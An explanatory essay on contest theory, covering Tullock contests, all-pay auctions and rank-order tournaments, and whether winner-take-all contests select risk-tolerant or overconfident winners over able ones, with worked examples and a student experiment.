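# Contest theory and the selection of risk-tolerant, overconfident winners

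## What a contest is, and the claim that contests favour the bold

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend effort or money to win a prize and cannot recover what they spend. Promotions, lawsuits, election campaigns and wars are examples, as are patent races, in which firms spend on research and the first to invent gets the patent. Contest theory models these competitions. Much of it concerns how much rivals spend and how much of that spending is wasted, but it also has implications for what sort of person wins.

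The Orteig Prize is an example of a winner-take-all contest, in which the first-placed contestant gets the whole prize. In 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 to the first aviator to fly non-stop between New York and Paris. For years nobody tried. In September 1926 the French war ace René Fonck crashed on take-off in an aircraft that had cost its designer $100,000, and two of the four men aboard died. The next spring two American naval pilots died on a test flight, and two Frenchmen disappeared after leaving Paris. On 21 May 1927 Charles Lindbergh, an airmail pilot, landed in Paris after flying alone for 33 and a half hours in a single-engined aeroplane, without a radio or a parachute. Two weeks later Clarence Chamberlin flew farther, to Germany, and received nothing from Orteig.

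Lindbergh may have been the best of these aviators, or only the one most willing to gamble. He took off while the weather was still clearing and his rivals were waiting, but he had reasons for flying alone in a single-engined aeroplane. According to PBS's *The Spirit of St. Louis*, he held that three engines would triple the chance of an engine failure, and that having one engine and one pilot would save weight and so extend the range. If each engine has a 2% chance of failing on the way, a single-engined aeroplane comes down on 2% of flights, one that needs all three of its engines on about 6%, and one that can stay up on any two of its three on roughly 0.1%. Lindbergh's choice was therefore sound if a three-engined aeroplane heavy with fuel could not fly on two engines, and a gamble if it could. The Minnesota Historical Society's *New York-to-Paris Flight* records that he had also reckoned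 the crossing would be "less hazardous than flying mail for a single winter". His one successful flight cannot show whether that estimate was accurate or overconfident.

### Three models of a contest

Economists mostly use three models of contests, which *Simple Equilibria in General Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019) compares. Each model has a rule that turns the players' efforts into chances of winning, and the rules differ in how much the outcome depends on luck. To compare them, suppose player 1 puts in 60 units of effort or money and player 2 puts in 40.

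In a Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effective effort. March and Sahm, in *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, write player 1's chance as

p₁ = θ₁x₁ / (θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)

where x is effort, θ is ability, and effective effort is the product of the two. With equal abilities, player 1 wins with a chance of 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. If player 2 is twice as able, the 40 counts as 80 and player 1's chance falls to 60/140, about 43%. The model resembles a raffle in which effort buys tickets. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the example of two political parties whose chances of taking office equal their shares of the total advertising.

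The players also choose their efforts. As a benchmark, suppose that the prize R is worth 90, that player 1 is twice as able as player 2, and that both care only about their average winnings. One more unit of effort brings player 1 an expected gain of Rθ₁θ₂x₂ / (θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)². The expression for player 2 is the same with x₁ in place of x₂ in the numerator. Each player adds effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost, which is 1. This holds for both only when x₁ = x₂, which here means 20 units each. Because their efforts are equal, the odds depend only on ability. The abler player is therefore the favourite when rivals differ only in ability, and in this example wins two times in three.

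A common variant raises each effort to a power m. With equal abilities, a player who puts in 60 units of effort against a rival's 40 wins 69% of the time when m = 2 and 88% when m = 5. As m grows without limit, the chance that the player with the larger effort wins approaches 100%.

That limit has the same winning rule as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bid always wins and every bidder pays their bid. Player 1's chance of winning is 1 if x₁ > x₂, 0 if x₁ < x₂, and one half if the bids tie. The Cato Institute's *Rent Seeking 101* describes a classroom version in which a teacher offers $100 to the highest bidder and keeps all the bids. The teacher calls it a "Tullock lottery", but it is an all-pay auction. A student who bids $30 against $31 loses both the $30 and the prize, and the teacher sometimes makes a profit of $50 or more.

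No fixed pair of bids is stable in this game. The best reply to a known bid of 30 is 31, the best reply to 31 is 32, and so on until the bids approach the full value of the prize. At that point it is better to bid nothing, and the cycle restarts. The players must therefore randomise in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing their own plan alone. With two equal players and a prize of 100, each draws a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 100. A bid of 30 then wins 30% of the time, so its average winnings of 30 equal its cost.

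A rank-order tournament brings luck back in. Output is effort plus luck, and the highest output wins. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen developed the model to study pay that depends on a worker's rank instead of on output, as the title of Lazear and Rosen (1979), *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, indicates. In the version that Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) use in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, ability multiplies effort, and player 1's chance is

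P₁ = G(θ₁a₁ − θ₂a₂)

where a is effort and G(d) is the probability that player 2's luck exceeds player 1's by no more than d. With equal abilities (θ = 1 for both), player 1 leads by 20. If the difference in luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40, that lead wins 69% of the time. If the standard deviation is 200, it wins only 54% of the time.

These formulas have no term for courage. A contestant's attitude to risk can change the result only by affecting whether they enter, how much effort or money they stake, and, where the rules allow it, how widely they spread the possible outcomes.

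### Risk tolerance, overconfidence and judgment

The word "bold" covers several traits that need not occur together. Risk tolerance is a stable preference, measured by how little a person must be paid to accept a gamble. March and Sahm describe preferences with the function u(z) = (1 − e^(−αz)) / α, where z is wealth and a larger α means a stronger dislike of risk. A coin toss that pays $100 or nothing pays $50 on average. A person with α = 0.01 per dollar values the toss at $38, so they would need an extra $12 to choose it over a safe $50. A person with α = 0.002 values it at about $47.50 and needs only $2.50. The second person is more risk-tolerant, though both may judge the odds correctly.

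Risk-taking is the act of choosing a gamble with widely spread outcomes, and a cautious person may also do it when the rules reward it. The Minnesota Historical Society notes that Lindbergh hurried from St. Louis to New York because he feared somebody else would win if he lingered. A timid pilot with the same rivals would have had the same reason to hurry.

Overconfidence is a matter of belief, and Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, divide it into three kinds. Overestimation is overrating one's own ability or performance, as when a student believes she answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but answered only three. Overplacement is overrating one's rank among others, as when she thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is overrating the accuracy of one's beliefs. Researchers measure it by asking people for a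 range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

These errors can run in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own performance yet wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks the pattern reverses. The researchers argue that people know little about their own results and even less about other people's, so they pull both guesses towards what they expected beforehand, and pull the guess about others further. For example, a student expects everyone to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz is hard and everyone scores 2. Her gut feeling about her own score is accurate. If quiz difficulty, students' performance on a given quiz and the error in gut feelings all vary by the same amount, her best estimate is 3 for herself and 4 for the others.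 She overestimates her score by one point and places herself one point below the others, although they all scored the same. Had everyone scored 8, she would have guessed 7 for herself and 6 for the others. Contests award prizes by rank, so evidence that people overrate their own performance at a hard task does not show that they overrate their chance of beating others at it.

Judgment is the ability to estimate chances and consequences accurately and to act on those estimates. It is not the opposite of risk tolerance. A professional poker player who knows the odds of every hand and gladly stakes a month's income on a 51% chance is very risk-tolerant but not overconfident, and may have excellent judgment. A saver who hates risk but puts everything into one flat, certain that local prices cannot fall, is both cautious and overprecise. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes the same distinction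 about young people, who seem to make riskier choices than their elders but may be more risk-tolerant rather than more overconfident.

Risk tolerance and overconfidence are harder to tell apart from outside. A 10% chance of winning $100 is worth $10 on average. Someone who pays $12 for it may enjoy gambling, or may dislike gambling but believe the chance is 20%. An observer who sees only the payment can't tell which without measuring the person's belief about the odds separately from their preference for risk.

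### Selection, incentive and after-effect

The winners of a contest might be unusually bold for several reasons. One is selection, meaning that they were bolder than their rivals before the contest began and this helped them win. Another is incentive. The rules may reward long shots so well that every contestant takes them, in which case the winner is no bolder by temperament than the losers and would behave differently under other rules. Finally, winning may itself make people bolder, since someone who has just beaten a strong field and been praised for it may come to think more highly of their own ability.

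The distinction affects how we expect the winner to behave in office. Winners keep a trait that the contest selected for, but behaviour that the rules induced should fade once the rules no longer apply. An after-effect leaves an overconfident person in charge even if the contest picked the ablest candidate. Researchers need measurements from before the contest to separate these cases, and such measurements are scarce. Collins remarks in *Overconfidence* that stories about overconfidence leading to someone's downfall rarely include an assessment of it from before the event. They also confuse different kinds of overconfidence. The common belief that one drives better than average (overplacement) is not evidence that overestimation caused a corporate merger.

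It also matters with whom one compares the winners. Imagine a town of 1,000 people, of whom 200 are bold and 800 are cautious. One in ten of the bold enters a contest, and one in forty of the cautious, so the field consists of 20 bold and 20 cautious people. The organiser then draws the winner's name from a hat. There is an even chance that the winner is bold, although only a fifth of the town is, and the contest itself has rewarded nothing at all. More generally:

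odds that the winner is bold = odds in the population × ratio of entry rates × ratio of winning rates

In the town this comes to 1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1, or even odds. If each bold entrant were twice as likely to win as each cautious one, the odds would be 2 to 1. Comparing winners with the general public combines the two ratios. Comparing entrants with non-entrants isolates the effect of entry, and comparing winners with losing entrants isolates the effect of the contest. Lindbergh was extraordinarily bold by the standards of the public, but so were the six men who had already died pursuing the same prize.

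Comparing winners with losing entrants can mislead too, by understating how much boldness helps a given contestant. Able people may enter whether or not they are bold, because their chances are good, while people of little ability enter mainly if they are bold. The bold entrants may therefore be less able on average. A fair comparison needs entrants of equal ability, so again someone must have measured ability beforehand.

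### The selection claim

Organisations often use contests to find the most able candidate when they cannot observe ability directly. March and Sahm point out that the main loss in such a contest is usually the harm from choosing the wrong person, because the prize is small compared with the effects of what the winner goes on to do. They ask whether promotion contests select "competent experts or fearless gamblers". The selection claim is a strong answer for the highest stakes. It holds that a contest for a decisive advantage systematically picks winners for risk appetite over judgment.

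A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to beat all rivals from then on. The term adapts "decisive strategic advantage" from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination.

The selection claim combines five premises, any of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Risk-tolerant and overconfident people enter contests more often than other people do. This concerns entry alone, and it could hold even where a draw from a hat decides the winner.

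2. Once in, they win more often than equally able rivals. For this to be true their attitudes must lead them to stake more, or to gamble in a way that raises their chances, and the cautious must not respond in kind. Overconfidence could also cut the other way, since a contestant who feels sure of winning may see little need for effort.

3. This edge can outweigh differences in ability and judgment. A small advantage for the bold would tilt close contests and leave the ablest contestant as the favourite in the rest. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris put the question directly when they ask whether overconfidence can make the less able player the likelier winner. In auctions there is a further way for error to win, the winner's curse, in which the highest bid tends to come from whoever has most overestimated the prize.

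4. The reckless are not eliminated before the end. Gambles that raise the chance of winning one round may also raise the chance of ruin, and a long contest gives ruin more time to arrive. Fonck's crash took him out of the running in 1926.

5. The trait preceded the victory and outlasts it. Otherwise the boldness of winners is an incentive or an after-effect, and the contest has not selected for it. Even a trait that was there from the start matters less if the winner grows cautious once there is something to lose.

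## Risk tolerance when contestants stake effort or money

In the simplest contests, contestants choose only how much effort or money to stake, and they all judge the odds correctly. They can't choose between safe and risky strategies, as they can in the contests covered in the next section. The second premise of the selection claim is that risk-tolerant people win more often than equally able rivals. In these simple contests, that can be true only if they stake more.

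### Why dislike of risk can raise or lower a stake

Disliking risk gives a contestant one reason to stake less and another to stake more. Staking more in a contest is like buying more lottery tickets, and cautious people buy fewer of them. Economists call this the gambling effect. But a larger stake also lowers the chance of losing, which cautious people value for the same reason they buy insurance. This is the self-protection effect.

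Both effects appear in the rule by which a contestant decides when to stop spending. Take a Tullock contest between players with the exponential preferences described earlier. March and Sahm show that a player whose chance of winning is p keeps spending until one more dollar would raise that chance by only

(1 − p)β + pδ, where β = α / (1 − e^(−αR)) and δ = α / (e^(αR) − 1)

Here R is the prize and α measures how strongly the player dislikes risk. β is how much a dollar matters to a player who has lost, and δ is how much it matters to one who has won, both as a fraction of how much the player prefers winning to losing. Both equal 1/R for a risk-neutral player, who cares only about average winnings. As α rises, β rises because a missing dollar matters more to a cautious loser, and this produces the gambling effect. δ falls because a dollar matters little to a cautious winner, and this produces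 the self-protection effect.

The balance between them depends on p, so risk aversion makes a clear favourite stake more and everyone else stake less. Suppose the prize is $400. A risk-neutral player stops when another dollar would add only 0.25 percentage points to the chance of winning, whatever that chance is. If the chance is 50%, someone with α = 0.01 per dollar (the person who valued a coin toss for $100 at $38) stops when another dollar would add only 0.52 points, and so stakes less than the risk-neutral player. If the chance is 90%, the same person stops at 0.12 points, and so stakes more.

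At even odds, risk aversion lowers a player's stake only when it comes with prudence, which here means preferring to face a given gamble when richer. Spending more leaves a person poorer whether they win or lose, so a prudent person holds back. Sahm (2017), in *Risk aversion and prudence in contests*, gives the example of a risk-averse player with quadratic utility, who is not prudent, facing a risk-neutral one. Both stake a quarter of the prize and win half the time. The quadratic player cares only about the average and the variance of wealth. With a chance p of winning a prize R, the variance is p(1 − p)R², which peaks when p is one half, so a slightly larger stake barely changes it. For a wide range of contests, Sahm shows that the more risk-averse player stakes less and wins less often if that player is also the more prudent. Researchers usually find that the two traits go together, so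 in close contests the more risk-averse player should normally stake less.

### Equally able rivals

Two players with the same ability and the same dislike of risk have equal chances, and Sahm (2010), in *The Contest Winner*, calculates what they spend. The stake of each is

x = tanh(αR/2) / (2α)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. For a prize of $400, two risk-neutral players stake $100 each. Two players with α = 0.0025 stake $92 each, and two with α = 0.01 only $48. Because tanh never exceeds 1, there is also a ceiling of 1/(2α) on the stake. No prize, however large, brings the most cautious of these pairs above $50 each, whereas the pair with α = 0.0025 would go up to $200.

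Skaperdas and Gan, and later Cornes and Hartley (2003), found that when two players of equal ability have exponential preferences, the less risk-averse one stakes more and wins more often. Sahm adds that a larger prize widens the gap. This is the best support for the second premise from the theory of simple contests.

Some risk aversion can raise a player's chance of winning. March and Sahm prove that this chance either falls steadily as the player's own risk aversion increases or rises at first and then falls. Suppose the prize is $300 and an equally able rival has risk aversion α = 0.01. Their formulas give a risk-neutral player a 69% chance of winning and a mildly cautious player, with α = 0.005, a 75% chance. The chance falls to 50% for a player as cautious as the rival and to 5% for one with α = 0.02. The mildly cautious player has an advantage over the rival and stakes more to protect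 it, $70 compared with the risk-neutral player's $64. The rival responds by staking $24 instead of $29.

Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that under limited liability the more risk-averse contestant always has the better chance of winning. For example, if creditors or shareholders bear the loss, a loser may end up with the same wealth whatever they staked, so the stake reduces a player's wealth only after a win. Of the two effects, only self-protection then remains, and the more risk-averse player spends more. Without limited liability, Skaperdas and Gan found no general rule about which contestant has the better chance. They also found that attitudes to risk make no difference when the contestants divide the prize in shares that depend on effort, since nobody is then gambling.

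### When the less able player is the favourite

The third premise is that bolder contestants' advantage can outweigh differences in ability. To test it, March and Sahm consider a gifted player, who is more able but more risk-averse, and a venturesome player, who is less able but less risk-averse. In their main example, the gifted player has ability 1 and α = 1, and the venturesome player has ability 1/2 and α = 1/4. If one unit of money is $100, these values of α are the same as the 0.01 and 0.0025 per dollar used above.

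The prize at which the two have equal chances follows from the formula for equal players. At even odds each player faces the same decision as in a contest against a copy of themselves, and so makes the stake that Sahm calculated. The odds are even when these stakes, multiplied by ability, are equal:

θ₁ tanh(α₁R/2) / α₁ = θ₂ tanh(α₂R/2) / α₂

In the example this becomes tanh(R/2) = 2 tanh(R/8). Write t for tanh(R/8). The standard formula for four times an angle turns the left side into (4t + 4t³) / (1 + 6t² + t⁴), so the equation reduces to t⁴ + 4t² − 1 = 0. Its solution is t² = √5 − 2, which makes t about 0.486 and R about 4.245, or $425. The gifted player then stakes $49 and the venturesome one $97, and the gifted player's advantage in ability exactly offsets the other's larger stake.

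Solving the model for other prizes gives these results:

| Prize | Gifted player's stake | Venturesome player's stake | Venturesome player's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $190 | $44 | $34 | 28% |
| $300 | $58 | $56 | 32% |
| $425 | $49 | $97 | 50% |
| $600 | $28 | $142 | 71% |

For a prize of a few cents, both players stake almost the same amount, and the gifted player wins two times in three. Raising the prize at first helps the gifted player, whose chance of winning peaks at 72% when the prize is about $190. Above that, the risk-tolerant player's chance rises. When the prize is $600, the gifted player stakes half as much as at $300, because they are cautious and avoid large stakes that will probably be lost.

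By March and Sahm's general theorem, if the ratio of abilities is at least as large as the ratio of risk aversions, the gifted player is the favourite at every prize, and a larger prize increases their advantage. If the ratio of risk aversions is larger, the venturesome player becomes the favourite once the prize is big enough, because stakes have a ceiling. When the prize is very small, both players stake about the same, so the more able player is the favourite. When it is very large, each stake approaches 1/(2α) at even odds, so the favourite is the player with the higher ratio of ability to risk aversion. In the example, that ratio is 1 for the gifted player and 2 for the venturesome one. Whichever player is the favourite, their chance of winning approaches certainty as the prize grows without limit.

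This matters for the selection claim, which concerns the largest prizes. A very large prize magnifies whichever difference between rivals is proportionally greater, so it selects for risk tolerance only if they differ more in their attitudes to risk than in their ability. March and Sahm think this is common among people who have already chosen an occupation that suits their abilities. In such cases, an employer looking for the ablest manager should limit the pay rise that comes with promotion. March and Sahm apply the same reasoning to lawsuits, where a risk-averse individual with a strong case may be likely to lose to a nearly risk-neutral company if the sum in dispute is large enough.

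The size of the effect depends on an assumption about wealth. With exponential preferences, people treat a $400 gamble the same way whether they own $1,000 or $1 million. Under constant relative risk aversion, the usual alternative, people judge a gamble in proportion to their wealth, so the same stake worries a rich contestant less. March and Sahm's calculations for these preferences show the same pattern, but usually a smaller effect.

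### An experiment with students

March and Sahm tested the model on 192 students in Munich. Each student first made ten choices between a sure 180 points and a lottery for 400 points, with the chance of winning the lottery rising from 10% to 100%. The number of times a student took the sure amount measured their dislike of risk. The students then played 30 rounds in randomly matched pairs and could spend up to 600 points per round on tickets in a Tullock contest. The prize was 200 points for the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points, worth €10, for the last ten. In half the sessions, every point bought one ticket. In the others, one member of each pair received two tickets per point, which made that student twice as able. Before each round, the students saw how often their opponent had taken the sure amount.

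At the lower prize, being less able than the opponent reduced the less risk-averse student's chance of winning by about 21 percentage points compared with a contest between equally able students, and being more able raised it by about 24. Risk aversion was associated with a lower chance of winning among students who were no more able than their opponents and a higher chance among those who were more able, as the inverted U implies. The associations with risk aversion were statistically significant only at the lower prize.

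The less able but less risk-averse student never became the favourite, so the crossover did not appear. When two students were equally able and differed slightly in their attitudes to risk, raising the prize to 1,000 points increased the less risk-averse student's chance of winning by 8 to 10 percentage points. When that student was also less able, the increase was at most 4 percentage points and could have been random variation.

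March and Sahm suggest that a still higher prize might have been enough, but their own measurements give some reason to doubt it. They estimate that α per 100 points is between 0.10 and 0.31 for a student who took the sure amount five times, and between 0.53 and 0.81 for one who took it seven times. At the midpoints of these ranges, the formula for even odds implies that once the prize passes about 670 points, the first student is the favourite against a second who is twice as able. A prize of 1,000 should therefore have been enough for such a pair. Attitudes to risk also mattered less at the higher prize, although the model implies that they should have mattered more. The students may not have treated a €10 prize as a serious risk. In contests between equals, they staked an average of 255 points for the 1,000-point prize, slightly more than the 250 that risk-neutral players would stake.

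The experiment therefore supports the second premise, at least for modest stakes, but gives little support to the third. Risk tolerance helped students against equally able opponents but did not make up for a twofold disadvantage in ability.

### When the highest bid always wins

Risk-tolerant contestants have an advantage in a Tullock contest that depends on luck helping to decide the winner. In an all-pay auction, where luck plays no part once the bids are in, the more risk-averse of two bidders is more likely to win.

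A risk-neutral bidder for a prize of $100 will bid $50 only if that bid wins at least half the time, which is why two such bidders spread their bids evenly between $0 and $100. Chen, Ong and Segev (2017), in *Heterogeneous risk/loss aversion in complete information all-pay auctions*, work out what happens when attitudes to risk differ. For a prize v, a bidder with exponential preferences is indifferent between bidding x and bidding nothing if the bid wins with probability

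K(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / (1 − e^(−αv))

A bidder with risk aversion α = 0.01 competing for a $100 prize must win 62% of the time for a $50 bid to be worth the risk, which requires the rival to bid less than $50 that often. In equilibrium, one bidder's caution therefore lowers the other's bids. If the rival is risk-neutral, the cautious bidder still bids uniformly at random between $0 and $100, averaging $50, while the rival averages about $42, and the cautious bidder wins 58% of the time.

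A larger prize widens the risk-averse player's advantage in an all-pay auction, as it does the less risk-averse player's advantage in a Tullock contest. By the two models' formulas, a risk-neutral player competing for $400 against an equally able, risk-averse rival (α = 0.01) wins 76% of Tullock contests but only 23% of all-pay auctions.

Ireland (2004) also found that in contests won by the highest spender, more risk-averse players may be more aggressive, even though total spending falls when everyone is more risk-averse. According to *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions* (Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels, 2025), two firms that compete repeatedly through bidding software can reach an equilibrium in which both choose a risk-averse bidder for an all-pay auction. In a first-price auction, where only the winner pays, they choose a risk-seeking bidder in equilibrium.

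Such contests may not simply favour the timid, for two reasons. First, the equilibrium is delicate. Each bidder randomises in the way that keeps the other indifferent, but has no reason of their own to use exactly those odds. Second, cautious people may not take part. Chen and colleagues find that, with three or more potential bidders, the more risk-averse players either bid higher than the rest or drop out. For example, if the prize is $100 and three players have α = 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, they cannot all bid across the whole range from $0 to $100. In one equilibrium, the most cautious player stays out and the other two compete, though the player who drops out need not be the most cautious.

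The practical conclusions depend on the model. March and Sahm discuss promotion contests between men and women, as do Chen and colleagues, and both start from studies that found women more risk-averse on average. In March and Sahm's model, the average man is the favourite when the difference in pay is large. In the all-pay auction, women may be more likely to withdraw, but those who compete work harder than the men and win more often.

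So far each bidder has known how much the prize is worth to the others. Fibich, Gavious and Sela (2006), in *All-pay auctions with risk-averse players*, assume instead that each bidder knows only their own valuation, and that all of them are equally risk-averse. Those who value the prize little expect to lose, so they bid less than risk-neutral bidders would. Those who value it highly are afraid of losing it and bid more. Suppose there are two bidders whose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that their utility is x − εx², where ε measures dislike of risk. Their bids are then approximately

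b(v) = v²/2 + ε(v⁴/2 − v³/3)

where v is now the bidder's own valuation. The term in brackets is negative when v is below 2/3 and positive above it. With ε = 0.25, a bidder with a valuation of 0.5 bids 0.122 instead of the risk-neutral 0.125, and a bidder with a valuation of 1 bids 0.542 instead of 0.5. Fibich and colleagues note that earlier experiments found the same pattern of low and high bids. Because everybody uses the same rule and it rises with v, the person who values the prize most still wins. A dislike of risk that all contestants share changes how much they spend and leaves the winner the same.

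Differences in attitude to risk again lead some contestants to withdraw. Chen and colleagues describe a model by Parreiras and Rubinchik (2010) in which contestants differ in both their valuation of the prize and their attitude to risk. If the cautious contestants are cautious enough, at least one of them bids either a large amount or nothing, depending on how much they value the prize.

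## When contestants can choose how much to gamble

In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered £500 for the best locomotive at the Rainhill Trials. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) uses the trials as an example of a contest in which entrants choose how much to gamble as well as how hard to work. One entrant, Cycloped, was fairly predictable because a horse powered it. Novelty, the first tank locomotive, might have been uniquely powerful but could also have failed spectacularly. The winner was Rocket, a steam locomotive that combined several of the latest innovations.

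Awarding a prize by rank encourages this kind of gambling because losing by a wider margin carries no extra penalty. An engineer whose locomotive breaks down on its first run receives nothing, the same as one whose locomotive comes a close second. A contestant who expects to come second can therefore accept a greater risk of disaster for a greater chance of an outstanding result.

### Leaders and laggards

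If one contestant trails another by one unit before luck is counted, and the difference in their luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the trailing contestant wins 16% of the time. That chance rises to 31% with a standard deviation of 2 and to 40% with a standard deviation of 4. The leader's chance falls from 84% to 69% and then to 60%, so the leader prefers less variance. More variance alone never raises the trailing contestant's chance above 50%, because luck of this kind is as likely to push them further back as to bring them forward.

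Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, also conclude that contestants in a range of contests should maximise the variability of their results when they are in a weak position and minimise it when they are in a strong one. A contestant's position may be weak because of low ability, a handicap or poor results so far. The same person may therefore gamble in one round and play safe in the next without any change of temperament.

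Whether gambling helps also depends on how many contestants win. In a large field of equally able contestants where the top 10% win, someone who doubles the standard deviation of their own results raises their chance of winning from 10% to 26%. If the top 90% win, the same change lowers it from 90% to 74%. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, show that the riskier option is best when fewer than half the contestants win and the safer one is best when more than half do, whatever the others choose. They also advise contestants to make their results less correlated with everyone else's when there are few winners, and more correlated when there are many.

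A leader can also protect a lead by imitating the follower. In a two-yacht race, the leading crew may change course whenever the other does, so that both boats get the same wind. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, analyse contests in which a leader and a follower simultaneously choose between a safe strategy and a risky one. They find that the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on the correlation between the two players' risky outcomes.

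Whether the leader gambles depends on the correlation, ρ, between the two players' gambles. If the gambles are normal, each with variance σ² and the same average as the safe strategy, the gap between the players has variance σ² when one player gambles and 2(1 − ρ)σ² when both do. When ρ is below one half, the gap varies more if both gamble than if only one does, so the leader plays safe and the follower gambles. When ρ is above one half, the leader would rather make the same choice as the follower, and the follower would rather make the opposite choice to the leader. Both must then randomise, and the leader sometimes gambles only to match the follower.

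Assuming that luck is symmetrical also understates what a trailing contestant can do. Imagine that a leader will score exactly 10, while a rival averages 9 and can't score below zero. The rival can choose a gamble that yields just over 10, and so wins, almost 90% of the time, and yields zero otherwise. The leader's best defence is to gamble too, spreading scores evenly between 0 and 20, which still averages 10. A score of x then beats the leader with probability at most x/20, so a rival who averages 9 wins at most 45% of the time, however they gamble.

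### Gambling in place of effort

Contestants can also gamble instead of working hard. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) lets the players in a rank-order tournament choose both the average and the spread of their output. In the only equilibrium, they take excessive risk and make little effort.

For example, suppose two equally able contestants compete for $1,000, and the difference in their luck has a standard deviation of 20 units of output. Near a tie, one more unit raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, which is worth $20, so both work until another unit would cost them $20. If one of them produced ten units less, that contestant would save $175 worth of effort. With the standard deviation still at 20, the chance of winning would fall from 50% to 31%, a loss of $191 in expected winnings. But if the contestant also gambled enough to double the standard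 deviation to 40, the chance would fall only to 40%, a loss of $99, which is less than the $175 saved. The rival has the same incentive to gamble and work less. Once the standard deviation is 40, an extra unit is worth only $10 to either of them, so both work less.

Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate output. An extreme result then loses, and contestants can settle on working hard and taking little risk. Hvide suggests that this may help explain why some workplaces have norms that promote mediocrity.

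Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, keeps the prize for coming first and adds a penalty for coming last. Consider three equally able contestants with independent, normally distributed luck, one of whom doubles the standard deviation of their results. That contestant's chances of coming first and of coming last both rise from 33% to 40%. If there is only a prize, the gamble raises the contestant's expected payoff. If the penalty is as large as the prize, the gain and the loss cancel out. Effort still raises the expected payoff, because it makes first place more likely and last place less likely. An organiser can therefore control effort and risk-taking separately by adjusting both amounts.

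Effort need not collapse even without such rules. In Hvide's model, output has no lower limit, but an inventor can't produce less than nothing. In the 2022 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues let contestants take any fair gamble, one that leaves their average output unchanged, as long as output never falls below zero. Contestants who work harder then have more to gamble with, so they still have a reason to make an effort.

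Gambling can even make effort cheaper. Suppose that x units of effort cost x² dollars, and that a contestant wants to be unpredictable by producing either 0 or 10 units. Tossing a coin to decide between no effort and 10 units of effort costs $50 on average. Putting in 5 units every time and staking them on a fair double-or-nothing bet gives the same outcomes for $25. With these costs and a prize of $100, Kim and colleagues' formulas imply that allowing gambling lowers average effort from 6.7 units per contestant to 5 when there are two contestants, but raises it from 1.8 to 2.2 when there are ten.

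In the main result of the 2025 version, Kim and colleagues find that when contestants can gamble, no division of the prize money produces more effort than winner-take-all, for a wide range of cost functions. If contestants cannot gamble and each unit of effort is harder than the last, a single prize produces the least effort of any division. If they can gamble under that same condition, every division produces the same average effort, and a single prize only makes the results more variable. That suits an organiser who wants one outstanding result, as the railway did, but one who dislikes erratic results may prefer to share the prize.

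### Finding the ablest when everyone can gamble

A contest that encourages effort may be bad at identifying ability. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, study contests between strong and weak contestants, who know their own type but not their rivals'. Strong contestants perform better on average, and r is the ratio of their average performance to that of weak contestants. Each contestant can take any fair gamble that keeps performance at or above zero, and the best performers win the available places.

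Weak contestants can either concede to the strong or challenge them. Those who concede try to beat only the other weak contestants and hope that some places will be left over. Those who challenge do so by gambling. If r is 2, a weak contestant can copy a strong one's strategy half the time and score zero the other half. This keeps the weak contestant's average score at the required level and lets them win half as often as a strong one. Conceding makes sense when there are many places, but weak contestants challenge when the field is large and the places are few, because beating only the other weak contestants is then rarely enough to win a place.

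Once they do, each strong contestant wins r times as often as each weak one, and

chance that a winner is strong = θr / (θr + 1 − θ)

where θ is the share of strong people in the population from which the contestants come. The size of the field does not appear in this formula, so adding contestants no longer improves the winner. The table applies Fang and Noe's results to a contest with a single place, in which half the population is strong and strong contestants perform four times as well as weak ones.

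| Contestants | Chance that the winner is strong if nobody gambles | Chance if everyone can gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |
| 5 | 97% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% |

The loss is greater when talent is rare. If only 10% of people are strong and they perform twice as well as the rest, a field of 50 almost certainly contains a strong contestant, who would win if no one could gamble. When contestants can gamble, the winner is strong only 18% of the time. Fang and Noe attribute this result to the ability to gamble, because a larger field always raises the winner's expected ability when luck is outside the contestants' control.

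Lower standards can therefore improve selection. In one of Fang and Noe's examples, eight contestants are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and the strong perform twice as well. The organiser gains a point for every strong contestant selected and loses one for every weak contestant selected. If nobody gambled, offering four places would be best, with an average score of 2.9. With gambling, the average is 1.3 for four places, 1.7 for five and 1.9 for six. Six places are best because the weak then stop challenging the strong, who always finish ahead of them, even though the sixth place goes to a weak contestant about 85% of the time.

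When there is only one place, the organiser can reduce gambling by drawing the winner by lot from a shortlist. In the same example, a contestant drawn at random from the top five is as likely to be strong as the top performer, with a probability of two in three. By Fang and Noe's formulas, if the top performer always wins, contestants gamble on scores as high as 12, when a strong contestant averages 2. If the top five enter a draw, the highest score anyone aims for is 2.4.

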